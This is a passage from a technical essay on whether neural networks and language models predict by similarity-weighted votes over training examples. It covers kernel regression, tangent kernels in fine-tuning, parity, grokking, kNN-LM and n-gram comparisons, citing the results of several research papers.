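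Researchers disagree about why the similarity is local. According to *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (2026), Kamb and Ganguli attribute the locality to the design of the networks, as Niedoba and colleagues did in earlier work. Lukoianov and colleagues instead calculated the patches from correlations between pixels in the training images. If locality comes from the data, networks without convolutions should learn it too.

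Two recent results suggest that this locality comes at least partly from the data. The values of $q_j$ that Niedoba and colleagues fitted to a network resembled the Wiener filter, the best linear way to remove noise given the correlations in the data. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) extends the local account to diffusion transformers, which rely on attention. It describes attention as selecting and combining the relevant context, which another part of the network then uses to reconstruct the clean patch. For a simple statistical model of images, in which each pixel depends directly only on its neighbours, it proves that the error from ignoring distant pixels shrinks exponentially as the context grows. A network could therefore learn to use mainly nearby pixels just because distant ones add little information. However, the reconstruction step is a learned function and need not be a vote.

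### When a fixed kernel describes fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The parameters may move only a little, in which case the tangent kernel stays almost constant and the earlier formula for a fixed kernel applies. The fine-tuned model is then approximately

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+K(x,D)\left(K(D,D)+cI\right)^{-1}\left(\mathbf{y}-f_0(D)\right)$$

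where $f_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $D$ contains only the fine-tuning examples, and $c$ is larger when training stops earlier. This is kernel regression on the original model's errors, so some examples may have negative weights. The much larger pretraining dataset appears only through $f_0$ and the kernel. Even a perfect fit would therefore describe how a few examples shift a model, and not how the model came to know most of what it knows.

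In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested when kernel regression matches fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Kernel regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score on 12 of the tasks. Two models can score similarly without reaching their answers in the same way, so they checked two more conditions. The gradients had to stay roughly the same throughout fine-tuning, and adding a straight-line extrapolation from the original model's gradients to its output had to recover at least half of the improvement. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met all the conditions. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand, and requiring only half of the improvement is fairly lenient.

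The table shows the accuracy on five tasks with 64 examples per label.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

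How closely the kernel matches fine-tuning depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. RoBERTa learned by filling in missing words. Adding "It was ___" to a review, with "great" and "terrible" as the possible answers, turns sentiment classification into the same kind of problem. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a very wide network follows a fixed kernel if the pretrained model already comes close to solving the task in this form, because its parameters then need to change very little. On tasks where the kernel was only 3 percentage points behind fine-tuning with a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind without one. The prompt for classifying questions was just a colon, which may explain the kernel's poor result there.

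Closeness to the right answer explains only part of the kernel's performance. The kernel did badly on MNLI and SNLI even though the pretrained model was already well above chance on them, and it did well on two other sentence-comparison tasks where the pretrained model was close to chance. The size of the training steps also matters. Kernel regression could solve the news task, but the most accurate fine-tuning runs with Adam used a higher learning rate and did not follow a fixed kernel. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a solution near the pretrained model exists for this task, but that the most successful runs take a more complicated path.

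One can also deliberately keep the model close to its starting point. Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance between the parameters $\theta$ and their pretrained values $\theta_0$. They prove that, for squared error, this distance is at most proportional to $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$ after training time $t$. This bound levels off as training continues, whereas without the penalty it would keep growing with $t$. They also bound the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its fixed-kernel approximation, though that bound keeps growing with training time.

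The table shows the SST-2 results from testing the penalty on RoBERTa-base, trained with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters. KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and is zero when they match exactly.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | KL divergence from the fixed-kernel model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
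| 1 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings the model closer to the approximation with little loss of accuracy. On this task, only fairly strong penalties narrowed the gap, and the weakest ones slightly widened it. Even the smallest gap is large if the figures are averages per example. For comparison, the divergence is about 0.33 when one model gives a label 60% and the other gives it 95%. On a grammar task, the divergence fell from 0.21 without the penalty to 0.14 at $\lambda=10$, with almost no change in accuracy, but at $\lambda=50$ accuracy dropped by five percentage points.

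## What can a network learn that a vote among neighbours cannot?

A vote among neighbours works when similar inputs usually have the same label. In some tasks, a short rule determines every label, but inputs that are similar by any obvious measure do not usually share one. Networks can learn several of these tasks, so either their predictions are not votes among neighbours, or training has given them a very unusual measure of similarity.

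### Neighbours run out in high dimensions

The bandwidth of a kernel smoother has to balance two kinds of error. For $n$ training examples, $d$ input dimensions and bandwidth $h$, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, give the expected squared error, leaving out label noise, as

$$\frac{C_1}{nh^d}+C_2h^4$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The number of examples within one bandwidth of the new input is roughly proportional to $nh^d$. If that number is small, the average is unreliable, which is the first term. A wider kernel brings in more examples, but their labels are less relevant, which is the second. With the best bandwidth, the error shrinks only as $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. A task that takes 100 examples in one dimension therefore takes about 10,000 in six dimensions, a million in eleven and $10^{20}$ in forty-six. This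 is the curse of dimensionality.

Bengio and colleagues add that if the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, only the dimension of that surface matters. The forum post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* applies a similar idea to networks, though it calls its overall model a "hot take". The post argues that the training points are too far apart for "local" to mean anything unless the network first maps its inputs to low-dimensional features.

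### Parity: every nearest neighbour is wrong

A string of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of ones, and odd parity otherwise. Flipping any one bit reverses the label.

Suppose a kernel smoother has seen seven of the eight three-bit strings and has to label the missing one, 000, which is even. Its three nearest neighbours (001, 010 and 100) are all odd. The three strings two flips away are even, and 111 is odd. A Gaussian kernel multiplies the similarity by the same factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each flipped bit. The vote is then $3\gamma+\gamma^3$ for "odd" and $3\gamma^2$ for "even", and the wrong label wins by

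$$3\gamma-3\gamma^2+\gamma^3=1-(1-\gamma)^3$$

This margin is positive at every bandwidth. At $\gamma=0.5$, "even" gets 32% of the vote. If the kernel is widened until every vote counts equally, "even" still gets only three votes of seven, or 43%. For strings of $d$ bits the margin is $1-(1-\gamma)^d$, which is also positive, so the smoother gets the missing string wrong even after seeing all the others.

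Allowing negative weights doesn't help either. If we code "even" as 1 and "odd" as −1, kernel regression with the same kernel gives weight $\gamma$ to strings one flip away, $-\gamma^2$ to those two flips away and $\gamma^3$ to 111. The odd strings therefore get positive weights and the even strings negative ones, so all seven examples push the prediction towards "odd". At $\gamma=0.5$ the prediction is −2.4, but the correct value is 1.

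Bengio and colleagues prove a more general result about sums of equal-width Gaussians centred on bit strings, with positive or negative coefficients and an added constant. To get the parity of every $d$-bit string right, such a sum needs non-zero coefficients on at least half of the $2^d$ strings. For 50 bits that is over 560 trillion examples, although a program can compute parity in a few lines by counting the ones. If the Gaussians can be centred anywhere, $d+1$ of them are enough, so the difficulty comes from having to centre them on examples.

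However, a network may be unable to find a rule even when the rule is short. In a harder version of the task, the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. According to the Alignment Forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, no new architecture will solve this problem in general. Networks do learn it when the subset is small, as it is in most experiments.

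### Averaging labels compared with solving for coefficients

Kernel regression fails on parity too, but on many simpler tasks it needs far less data than a smoother. The analysis by Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan of points on a high-dimensional sphere gives a clear example. Suppose the correct output depends on the input only through its position $t$ along one direction, so that $f(x)=g(t)$. As the dimension grows, the smoother's prediction approaches $g(rt)$, where

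$$r\le\sqrt{1-n^{-2/d}}$$

In a high-dimensional space, almost all training points are nearly perpendicular to a new input, so averaging their labels pulls the prediction towards the middle. The smoother therefore predicts as if each input were closer to the middle than it is.

A smoother needs many examples to learn even a straight-line relationship, $g(t)=t$. To predict 90% of the correct value, it needs $r=0.9$, which by this formula takes about 16 million examples in 20 dimensions. Kernel regression with the plain dot product as its kernel recovers the function exactly from 20 noiseless examples, provided none of them is redundant. Dividing the smoother's predictions by $r$ would correct them, but its weights would then add up to more than one, so it would no longer be a vote.

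### Fixed kernels compared with learned features

Some tasks can in principle be learned from far less data than kernel regression needs with any fixed tangent kernel. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, prove this for a sawtooth function on a circle. They build it from a simpler function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying this function $L$ times in a row gives a wave with $2^{L-1}$ peaks, which a network with $L$ layers of two units each can compute exactly.

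The tangent kernel is biased towards smooth functions. A wave's size in the norm that kernel regression penalises grows with the square of its frequency, and making the kernel's network deeper changes this only by a constant factor. Kernel regression therefore needs at least on the order of $4^L$ examples, while the best possible method needs a number that grows only polynomially with $L$. Going from 10 layers to 20 multiplies the number kernel regression needs by about a million, while the upper bound for the best method grows about 16-fold, ignoring logarithms. A local vote has a similar problem, because it needs examples on every tooth and each extra layer doubles the number of teeth.

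The theorem assumes inputs spread evenly around the circle, noisy labels, squared error, and limits on the size of the network and its weights. More importantly, the best possible method need not be gradient descent. Ganguli and Constantinescu say that networks trained in the usual way fail to learn the sawtooth even at moderate $L$. The theorem therefore shows what a fixed kernel fails to learn, but not that networks trained in the usual way learn it.

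The experiments used parity over a few bits, which networks can learn. On this task, an ordinary two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than that of kernel regression with the tangent kernel. On smooth targets, the kernel did as well as the network or better. How much a network gains from learning its features depends heavily on the task.

### Grokking: from a memorised table to a rule

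In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. A network trained on part of the addition table first gets all its training sums right but almost all the others wrong. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other sums rises quickly, often to 100%. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking.

A vote based on the symbols themselves cannot answer the missing sums. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 40, and two sums are similar only if they share their first or second number. Changing just one number always changes the answer, so every training sum that shares one of these with a missing sum has the wrong answer for it, as in parity.

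Suppose the training examples are the addition table modulo 5 with 1 + 2 missing, and an example's similarity to 1 + 2 is 0.5 if it has the same first or second number and 0.25 otherwise. The correct answer, 3, has four examples, none of which shares a number in the same position, so it gets 4 × 0.25 = 1 vote. Every other answer has two examples that share a number and three that don't, so it gets 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 votes. The correct answer therefore gets the fewest votes, 12.5% of the total. The same happens for any modulus, as long as sharing a number doesn't lower the similarity.

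*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to regression with kernels that treat all symbols alike, as the tangent kernel of a newly initialised network does on average. The expected squared error of such a regression is at least half that of always outputting zero, unless it is trained on a constant fraction of the $p^2$ possible sums modulo $p$. A network that fits its training sums with a nearly maximal margin, relative to its largest weight, needs only about $p^{5/3}$ of them, ignoring logarithms, so the fraction it needs halves each time the modulus grows eightfold. The lower bound for kernels applies to squared error, and whether a similar one holds for accuracy is still open.

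This suggests an explanation for the delay. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the tangent kernel hardly changed while the network was fitting its training sums, and changed drastically afterwards. Early on, the network behaves like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, which can memorise the training sums but can't predict the others. A weak pressure towards small weights then slowly moves the network towards a solution that works on all sums. When they started training from much smaller weights, the kernel had to change before the network could fit the data, and the delay shrank or disappeared.

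Researchers have also worked out the rule the trained networks use. In the clock example, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2. The network represents each number by waves that encode such angles at several frequencies. Multiplying the waves for two numbers adds their angles, and the network scores each possible answer by how well that answer's waves match the result. Only the correct answer matches at every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes unneeded frequencies and leaves a clean version of this procedure.

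### Can a learned similarity rescue the vote?

Defenders of the weighted-vote hypothesis can reply that all these arguments assume a fixed kernel. Training might change the similarity measure until the right examples count as neighbours, so the final prediction could still be a vote.

Networks do change their measure of similarity in this way. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares two networks, one trained on a smooth wave and one on a square wave that jumps between two values. Nearby inputs had similar gradients in the first network, but in the second, even very close inputs could have quite different gradients if they were on opposite sides of a jump.

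Taken to its limit, though, the reply explains no more than a kernel built from the network's own predictions. Simon (2022), in *On Kernel Regression with Data-Dependent Kernels*, asks which kernel is best if one can choose it after seeing the training labels. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the best possible prediction for $x$ given the data. The optimal kernel then satisfies

$$K^*(x_i,x_j)=y_iy_j,\qquad K^*(x,x_i)=y_i\,\bar f(x)$$

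Suppose cats have the label 1, dogs have −1, and the best prediction for a new picture is 0.6. The new picture's similarity is 0.6 to every cat and −0.6 to every dog, and kernel regression returns 0.6. But calculating those similarities requires already knowing the best prediction. Simon himself says that one could skip the kernel and use the best prediction directly.

Real networks are well short of this limit. Simon measures a kernel's alignment with the labels on a scale where his optimal kernel scores 1, and he cites two studies in which the alignment of trained networks' tangent kernels rose above 0.2. The useful question is therefore how much a network's predictions on a particular task depend on the learned similarity and how much they depend on the training examples.

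Results on parity over a few bits support the reply. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) used a recursive feature machine, which learns a kernel without a neural network. It fits a kernel regression, uses the fitted predictor to identify which input directions matter, stretches the inputs along those directions and then fits again. The label depended on four bits of a 50-bit string, and the machine found the right four when trained on 50,000 strings. With only 25,000 strings, its performance improved suddenly after a delay, as a network's does.

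Once the kernel ignores the other 46 bits, there are only 16 patterns, with about 3,100 training strings for each. All the strings with a given pattern have the same label, so even a plain vote would get every new string right. The kernel selects the relevant bits, and the examples supply the 16 labels. When the label depends on all the bits, reweighting them doesn't help. The kernel would have to compare something like the number of ones in each string, and counting them is already most of the calculation of the label.

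Modular addition is closer to that second situation. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) showed that recursive feature machines also grok. With modulus 61, the machine fitted its training sums exactly in every round, but its accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. So grokking doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent. Both the machines and ordinary networks learned features built from circulant matrices, which are tables of numbers in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

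They then transformed the inputs with circulant matrices of random numbers. This allowed an ordinary Gaussian kernel, which does no feature learning, to learn modular addition, and it did better than the machines that learned their own features. With the transformation, a network trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, whereas without it the network had not done so after 3,000.

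A small calculation shows why almost any circulant matrix will do. Its entries depend only on the difference between row and column, so we can write them as $c_0,\dots,c_{p-1}$. In a simple version of these kernels, the similarity between the sums $a+b$ and $a'+b'$ is

$$(c_{a-b'}+c_{a'-b})^2$$

with the subscripts taken modulo $p$. The two subscripts are equal exactly when $a+b=a'+b'$, so the kernel contains a test of whether two sums have the same answer. When they do, the two terms always reinforce each other.

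For modulus 5, let the numbers $c_0$ to $c_4$ be 0, 1, −1, −1 and 1. With 1 + 2 missing from the table, the correct answer now gets 12 votes and every other answer gets 6, so a plain vote chooses correctly. More generally, the correct answer always gets the most votes if the modulus is prime, the $c$'s are not all equal, and the training set contains the whole table. If entries are missing, the correct answer can fail to get the most votes, which is one reason to solve for coefficients rather than just count votes.

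This shows that a vote can complete the addition table, which supports the reply. But the difficult part is grouping sums with equal answers, and the similarity already does that. The examples only supply a label for each group. Saying that the network votes therefore wouldn't explain how it acquired such a similarity. The vote's probabilities may also differ from the network's. The vote above gives the correct answer a probability of only 33%, so it would be a poor description of a network that was nearly certain.

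Mallinar and colleagues also prove that kernel regression on the full table, with a suitable circulant matrix for each possible answer, computes the same function as the procedure with waves and angles. The function can therefore be written either as a sum over training examples or as a calculation that uses none.

### How far do real networks depart from fixed kernels?

Recent measurements mostly compare networks with kernel regression, so they show how much a network gains from learning its features, not how far its probabilities are from a vote. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared networks with kernel regression using each network's own tangent kernel. On functions built by combining a few inputs in steps, the network's error became orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's after about 1,000 training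 examples. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the two improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples.

They attribute this difference to how well the kernel suits the task before training. The tangent kernel of a convolutional network already favours local patterns, which are common in photographs. The results on parity and modular addition don't extend to all tasks, because ordinary similarity is as unhelpful as possible on those two.

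On everyday data the gain from a learned kernel can be small. Across 120 tabular datasets, Boix-Adsera and colleagues report that their learned kernel averaged 85.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the same kind of kernel without feature learning. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) reports a network and a fixed kernel within half a point of each other on a structural-mechanics benchmark. On a satellite task, however, the same outputs were a much simpler function of a network's learned features than of the raw inputs. The squared norm, which measures how complicated a function is for a given kernel, was 42 times smaller with the learned features.

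How much a network's kernel changes is a poor guide to how much the change helps. Göring and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the kernel changed about as much with shuffled labels, which leave only noise to learn, as with true ones. On the stepwise functions, true labels produced a larger change than shuffled ones, but rescaling the network's output removed this difference and hardly affected the network's error.

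Model size also affects networks differently from predictors with fixed features. In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) call a model complex if it treats most pairs of inputs as dissimilar. By this measure, random forests and models with fixed random features became more complex as they grew. Networks, whose features change during training, eventually became less complex as the number of units increased. A large network can therefore treat more pairs of inputs as similar than a smaller one does, even though it has more capacity to memorise individual examples.

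## Do language models predict by matching similar passages?

Under the weighted-vote hypothesis, a language model's voters are stretches of training text, and each one votes for the token that followed it. Given the prompt "London is the biggest city in", the model's probability for "England" should be the share of the similarity-weighted vote that comes from passages followed by "England". Each position in the training text supplies one voter, so a model trained on a trillion tokens has about a trillion voters.

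The oldest statistical language models do predict by similarity-weighted votes. An n-gram model finds every place in the training text where the last $n-1$ words of the prompt occur, and predicts the next word from how often each word followed them. It is a kernel smoother that gives a similarity of 1 to passages ending in the same $n-1$ words and 0 to everything else. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces the idea of n-gram models to Claude Shannon.

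### Exact matches run out

No value of $n$ works well. With $n=3$, the model uses only "city in", so the word "London" has no effect on the prediction. With a large $n$, the exact word sequence usually doesn't appear in the training text, so there is nothing to count. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the example "I was born in London and studied at Queen Mary", which is true of tens of thousands of people but had no exact match on Google.

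In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) let $n$ vary. Their program finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the training text and counts the tokens that followed it. They indexed 360 billion tokens and tested the program on human-written documents, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. The program gave the actual next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, it did so over 75% of the time, but for half the tokens the longest match was six tokens or shorter. It was good at finishing words and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr", but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which usually requires factual knowledge.

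A vote that works on new text therefore has to count passages with different wording. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, tried a simple version of this, in which predictions after a word like "enormous" also use some of the next-word counts of "big". This consistently lowered perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

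They also prove that contexts with similar internal vectors must have similar next-word probabilities. The last layer scores each word by multiplying the context's vector by a vector for that word. If no word vector is longer than $L$, two contexts at distance $\delta$ have scores that differ by at most $L\delta$ for every word. Turning scores into probabilities can at most double this gap, so each word's log-probability differs by at most $2L\delta$. The theorem holds for any model with an ordinary last layer, however the model computes its vectors, so it is not evidence that models predict by voting. It does explain why it makes sense to look for neighbours by comparing these vectors.

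### How kNN-LM adds a vote to a language model

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a vote over training passages and combined it with an ordinary language model. They called the result kNN-LM, for "k-nearest-neighbour language model". It works as follows:

1. Run the trained model over its training text. At every position, save the model's vector for the context, $k_i$, together with the token that came next, $w_i$. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this makes 103 million pairs.
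2. For a new prompt $x$, compute the vector $f(x)$ and find the 1,024 saved vectors closest to it.
3. Give each of these neighbours the weight $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its squared distance from $f(x)$. Divide by the total, then add up the weights of neighbours with the same next token.
4. Mix the result with the model's own probabilities:

$$p(y|x)=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i=y}e^{-d(k_i,f(x))}}{\sum_{i}e^{-d(k_i,f(x))}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y|x)$$

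The fraction is a Nadaraya–Watson estimator with a Gaussian kernel, computed over only the 1,024 nearest neighbours. The best value of $\lambda$ on WikiText-103 was 0.25, which gives the vote a quarter of the weight in the final prediction.

One test passage describes a rugby team that Joseph Warbrick organised, and breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The model alone gave the next word, "development", a probability of 12%. The vote gave it 99.8%, almost all from a single training sentence about Warbrick that contains the phrase "lasting impact on the development". Training passages that contained the exact words "impact on the" but were about other subjects got almost no weight. With $\lambda=0.25$, the mixture gave "development" about 34%.

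Voting over the training text alone lowered the model's perplexity on WikiText-103 by about 2.5 points, from 18.65 to 16.12, without any further training. The paper's headline figure of 15.79, an improvement of 2.9 points, also uses a cache of the earlier parts of the test document.

A model can learn which contexts are alike from a small collection of text, then use what it learned to find similar contexts in a much larger one. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and let it search 3 billion tokens when making predictions. Its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. They conclude that learning which contexts are alike may be easier than predicting the next word.

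### What the gain shows about the original model

If the model's own probabilities already matched this vote, mixing the two would change nothing. The improvement therefore shows that the model's predictions differ from this particular vote, though people sometimes cite the result as evidence of nearly the opposite. The predictions could still match a vote that uses another measure of similarity.

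*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that adding the vote improved the prediction of only 42% of test tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the vote helps most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-copies of training sentences. Used alone, the vote gives zero probability to any token that doesn't appear among its 1,024 neighbours, so its perplexity is infinite if the correct token is missing even once.

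Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, investigated which parts of kNN-LM account for its improvement. They point out that an ordinary output layer resembles the vote, because it compares the context's vector with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. One could call this a vote with 33,000 voters, one for each token, instead of the 150 million training positions in their version of kNN-LM. So they replaced the stored examples with a second output layer of the ordinary size. The table shows the results for two choices of vector, both from the model's last block of layers.

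| Mixed with the original model | Attention vectors | Final vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.75 | 21.75 |
| Second output layer, no stored examples | 20.35 | 20.69 |
| Vote over stored examples | 19.10 | 21.10 |

Xu and colleagues estimate that the second output layer recovers about 55% of the gain, so more than half of the benefit comes from combining predictions based on two different vectors and doesn't need a vote over examples. The vote adds very little when it uses the same final vectors as the model's output layer, probably because it is a worse predictor rather than because the model already resembles it. Choosing whichever of the model and the vote predicted each token better would lower perplexity to 16.25, so their predictions must often differ a lot.

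An earlier explanation was that the output layer is too small to express the probabilities that the vote produces. *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (Chiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by searching for final vectors that would make the layer reproduce kNN-LM's output. The vectors it found gave a perplexity of 16.76, compared with kNN-LM's 16.92. The output layer could therefore have made these predictions, but the rest of the network did not supply the right vectors.

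Chiang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant detail is part of the reason the vote helps. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sentences about 500 invented villagers in the form "[villager], who [description], is the parent of [child]", then tested it without the description. The model did much worse than it could have, and the vote lowered its perplexity from 19.66 to 17.69. But a small network trained on the same stored vectors and next tokens lowered it to 10.76. On WikiText the vote did better, with a perplexity of 16.92 against 18.68 for the small network. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed a similar test, which Chiang and colleagues take as a sign that bigger models won't solve the problem, though that model is now several generations old. They say it is still not fully clear why the vote helps.

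Memorising the training text improves predictions much less than the vote does. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second model until it predicted every training token perfectly, then mixed it with the original. Perplexity improved by 0.1, compared with 1.9 from the vote on the same data. Mixing in n-gram counts improved it by 0.2.

### Votes help recall more than reasoning

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) added votes from stored passages to three larger models. The passages came from either general text (610 million tokens) or mathematics textbooks (200 million tokens). The general passages lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 9.74 for Llama-2-7B and from 9.70 to 9.32 for Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on simple classification tasks rose slightly in most cases, but on reasoning tasks the vote usually made no difference or lowered scores. The next table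 shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article.

| Model | GSM8K alone | GSM8K with maths texts | HotpotQA alone | HotpotQA with general texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 13.5 | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.7 | 45.6 | 25.1 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 36.6 | 21.0 | 20.8 |

Most of these losses are too small to support Geng and colleagues' conclusion that votes significantly hurt reasoning. Their examples are more informative. In one, the model had to name an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia has both facts, but in separate paragraphs, and the search for neighbours retrieved only the names of *Stargate* actors. Each stored passage votes for its own next token, and no passage represents the overlap between two lists. Even when Geng and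 colleagues made sure the correct answer was always among the neighbours, the HotpotQA score rose only to 49.9.

This is a limit on votes over stored passages, but it doesn't rule out describing the original models as a vote. A different similarity measure might group the right passages together, but it would have to detect that the question has two conditions and check both.

A vote can also be used only to correct a network's errors. *ResMem*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), first trains a network, then stores its error, or residual, on each training example. For a new input, it adds the average residual of the nearest neighbours to the network's output. This improved accuracy at classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) and predicting the next token in web text. Residuals can be negative, so the result is not a vote over labels. It is closer in form to the sums over residuals that Domingos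 derived, but those sums describe the network itself, whereas ResMem adds a second predictor to it.

Yang and colleagues explain why this helps by proving error rates for a simple case, where the correct function is linear but the network can represent only a shrunken version of it. In $d$ dimensions with $n$ examples, the part of the error that the network can remove shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$, and the part left to the neighbours shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the first part takes about 2.8 times as much data, while halving the second in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much. With pure nearest-neighbour prediction, the whole error shrinks at the slower rate.

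ResMem adds nothing to a network that fits its training labels perfectly, because all the residuals are zero. Large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times and do not fit it perfectly, so ResMem can use the residuals of neighbouring examples to correct their predictions.

### How often do simple rules give the same answer?

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measures how often simple votes agree with a language model. Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on short children's stories and compared it with rules based on counts from the same stories. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule can require a match, ignore the token, or accept any token in its place. For "Roxy loved to", one rule looks up every sentence that starts with any word followed by "loved to". Each rule is a vote in which matching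 passages have a similarity of 1 and all others 0.

The most general set of rules chose the same most probable token as the model 78% of the time. A related experiment on Wikipedia found 68% agreement. These numbers are high, but Nguyen looked at the model's output for each token and then picked the rule that came closest to it. The table shows how much this affects the results.

| Rules allowed, up to seven tokens of context | Same top token as the model |
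|---|---|
| One fixed rule: longest matching ending | 56.7% |
| Best of all matching endings | 65.6% |
| Best of all subsets of tokens | 71.1% |
| Best of all rules, with wildcards | 78.0% |

Of these rules, only the fixed one could have predicted the model's choice in advance, and it was wrong 43% of the time on text simple enough for small children. Nguyen acknowledges that the other rules describe the model's predictions without explaining them. A rule can also match the model's top token without closely matching its probabilities.

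Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested models of up to 12 billion parameters at over 1,400 points in training. They predicted the log-probability that a model gave to a word from how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. Early in training, these three measures accounted for up to 98% of the variation. The figure later fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed above 50%. During this decline, the largest models began to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Much of the fit also comes from word frequency, which is the same for every context and so is hardly evidence that models match similar passages.

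Other results support the same conclusion. According to *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), the correlation between models' predictions and 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers learned arbitrary tables of next-symbol probabilities less well than plain counting did. Liu and colleagues, however, found that text from larger models agreed slightly more with the longest match in the training data, which they interpret as more memorisation. Still, outright copying is rare. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 reproduced the next 50 tokens of a training document in 0.2% to 2.8% of attempts, depending on how often the passage occurred.

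In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set tasks where matching the wording should give the wrong answer. They described invented languages to several models without giving any examples. In one test, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When the researchers asked for a story in a language made from those pairs, the listed pairs made up between 57% and 71% of the letter pairs in the typical output of three models. When they kept the list in the prompt but asked for a story in ordinary English, the figure was about 2% or less, so the models were not just echoing the prompt. A fourth model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

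For two harder translation tasks, Zimmerman and colleagues ran infini-gram searches over large training collections with 12 versions of the prompts. Only one version produced a token from the correct answer, and it was out of order, yet some models gave completely correct translations. This is good evidence against matching by wording, but the models may still match passages at a more abstract level. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that almost anything counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough.

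### Stored programs and mechanised traditions

The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a more abstract kind of matching, in which a language model stores programs as well as answers. After seeing many equations like $3x+5=2$, the model would keep a general template for solving $ax+b=c$ and apply it to new numbers. He thinks it can also interpolate between templates, but cannot build a new program out of simpler ones unless it is inside a search procedure that tries many candidates.

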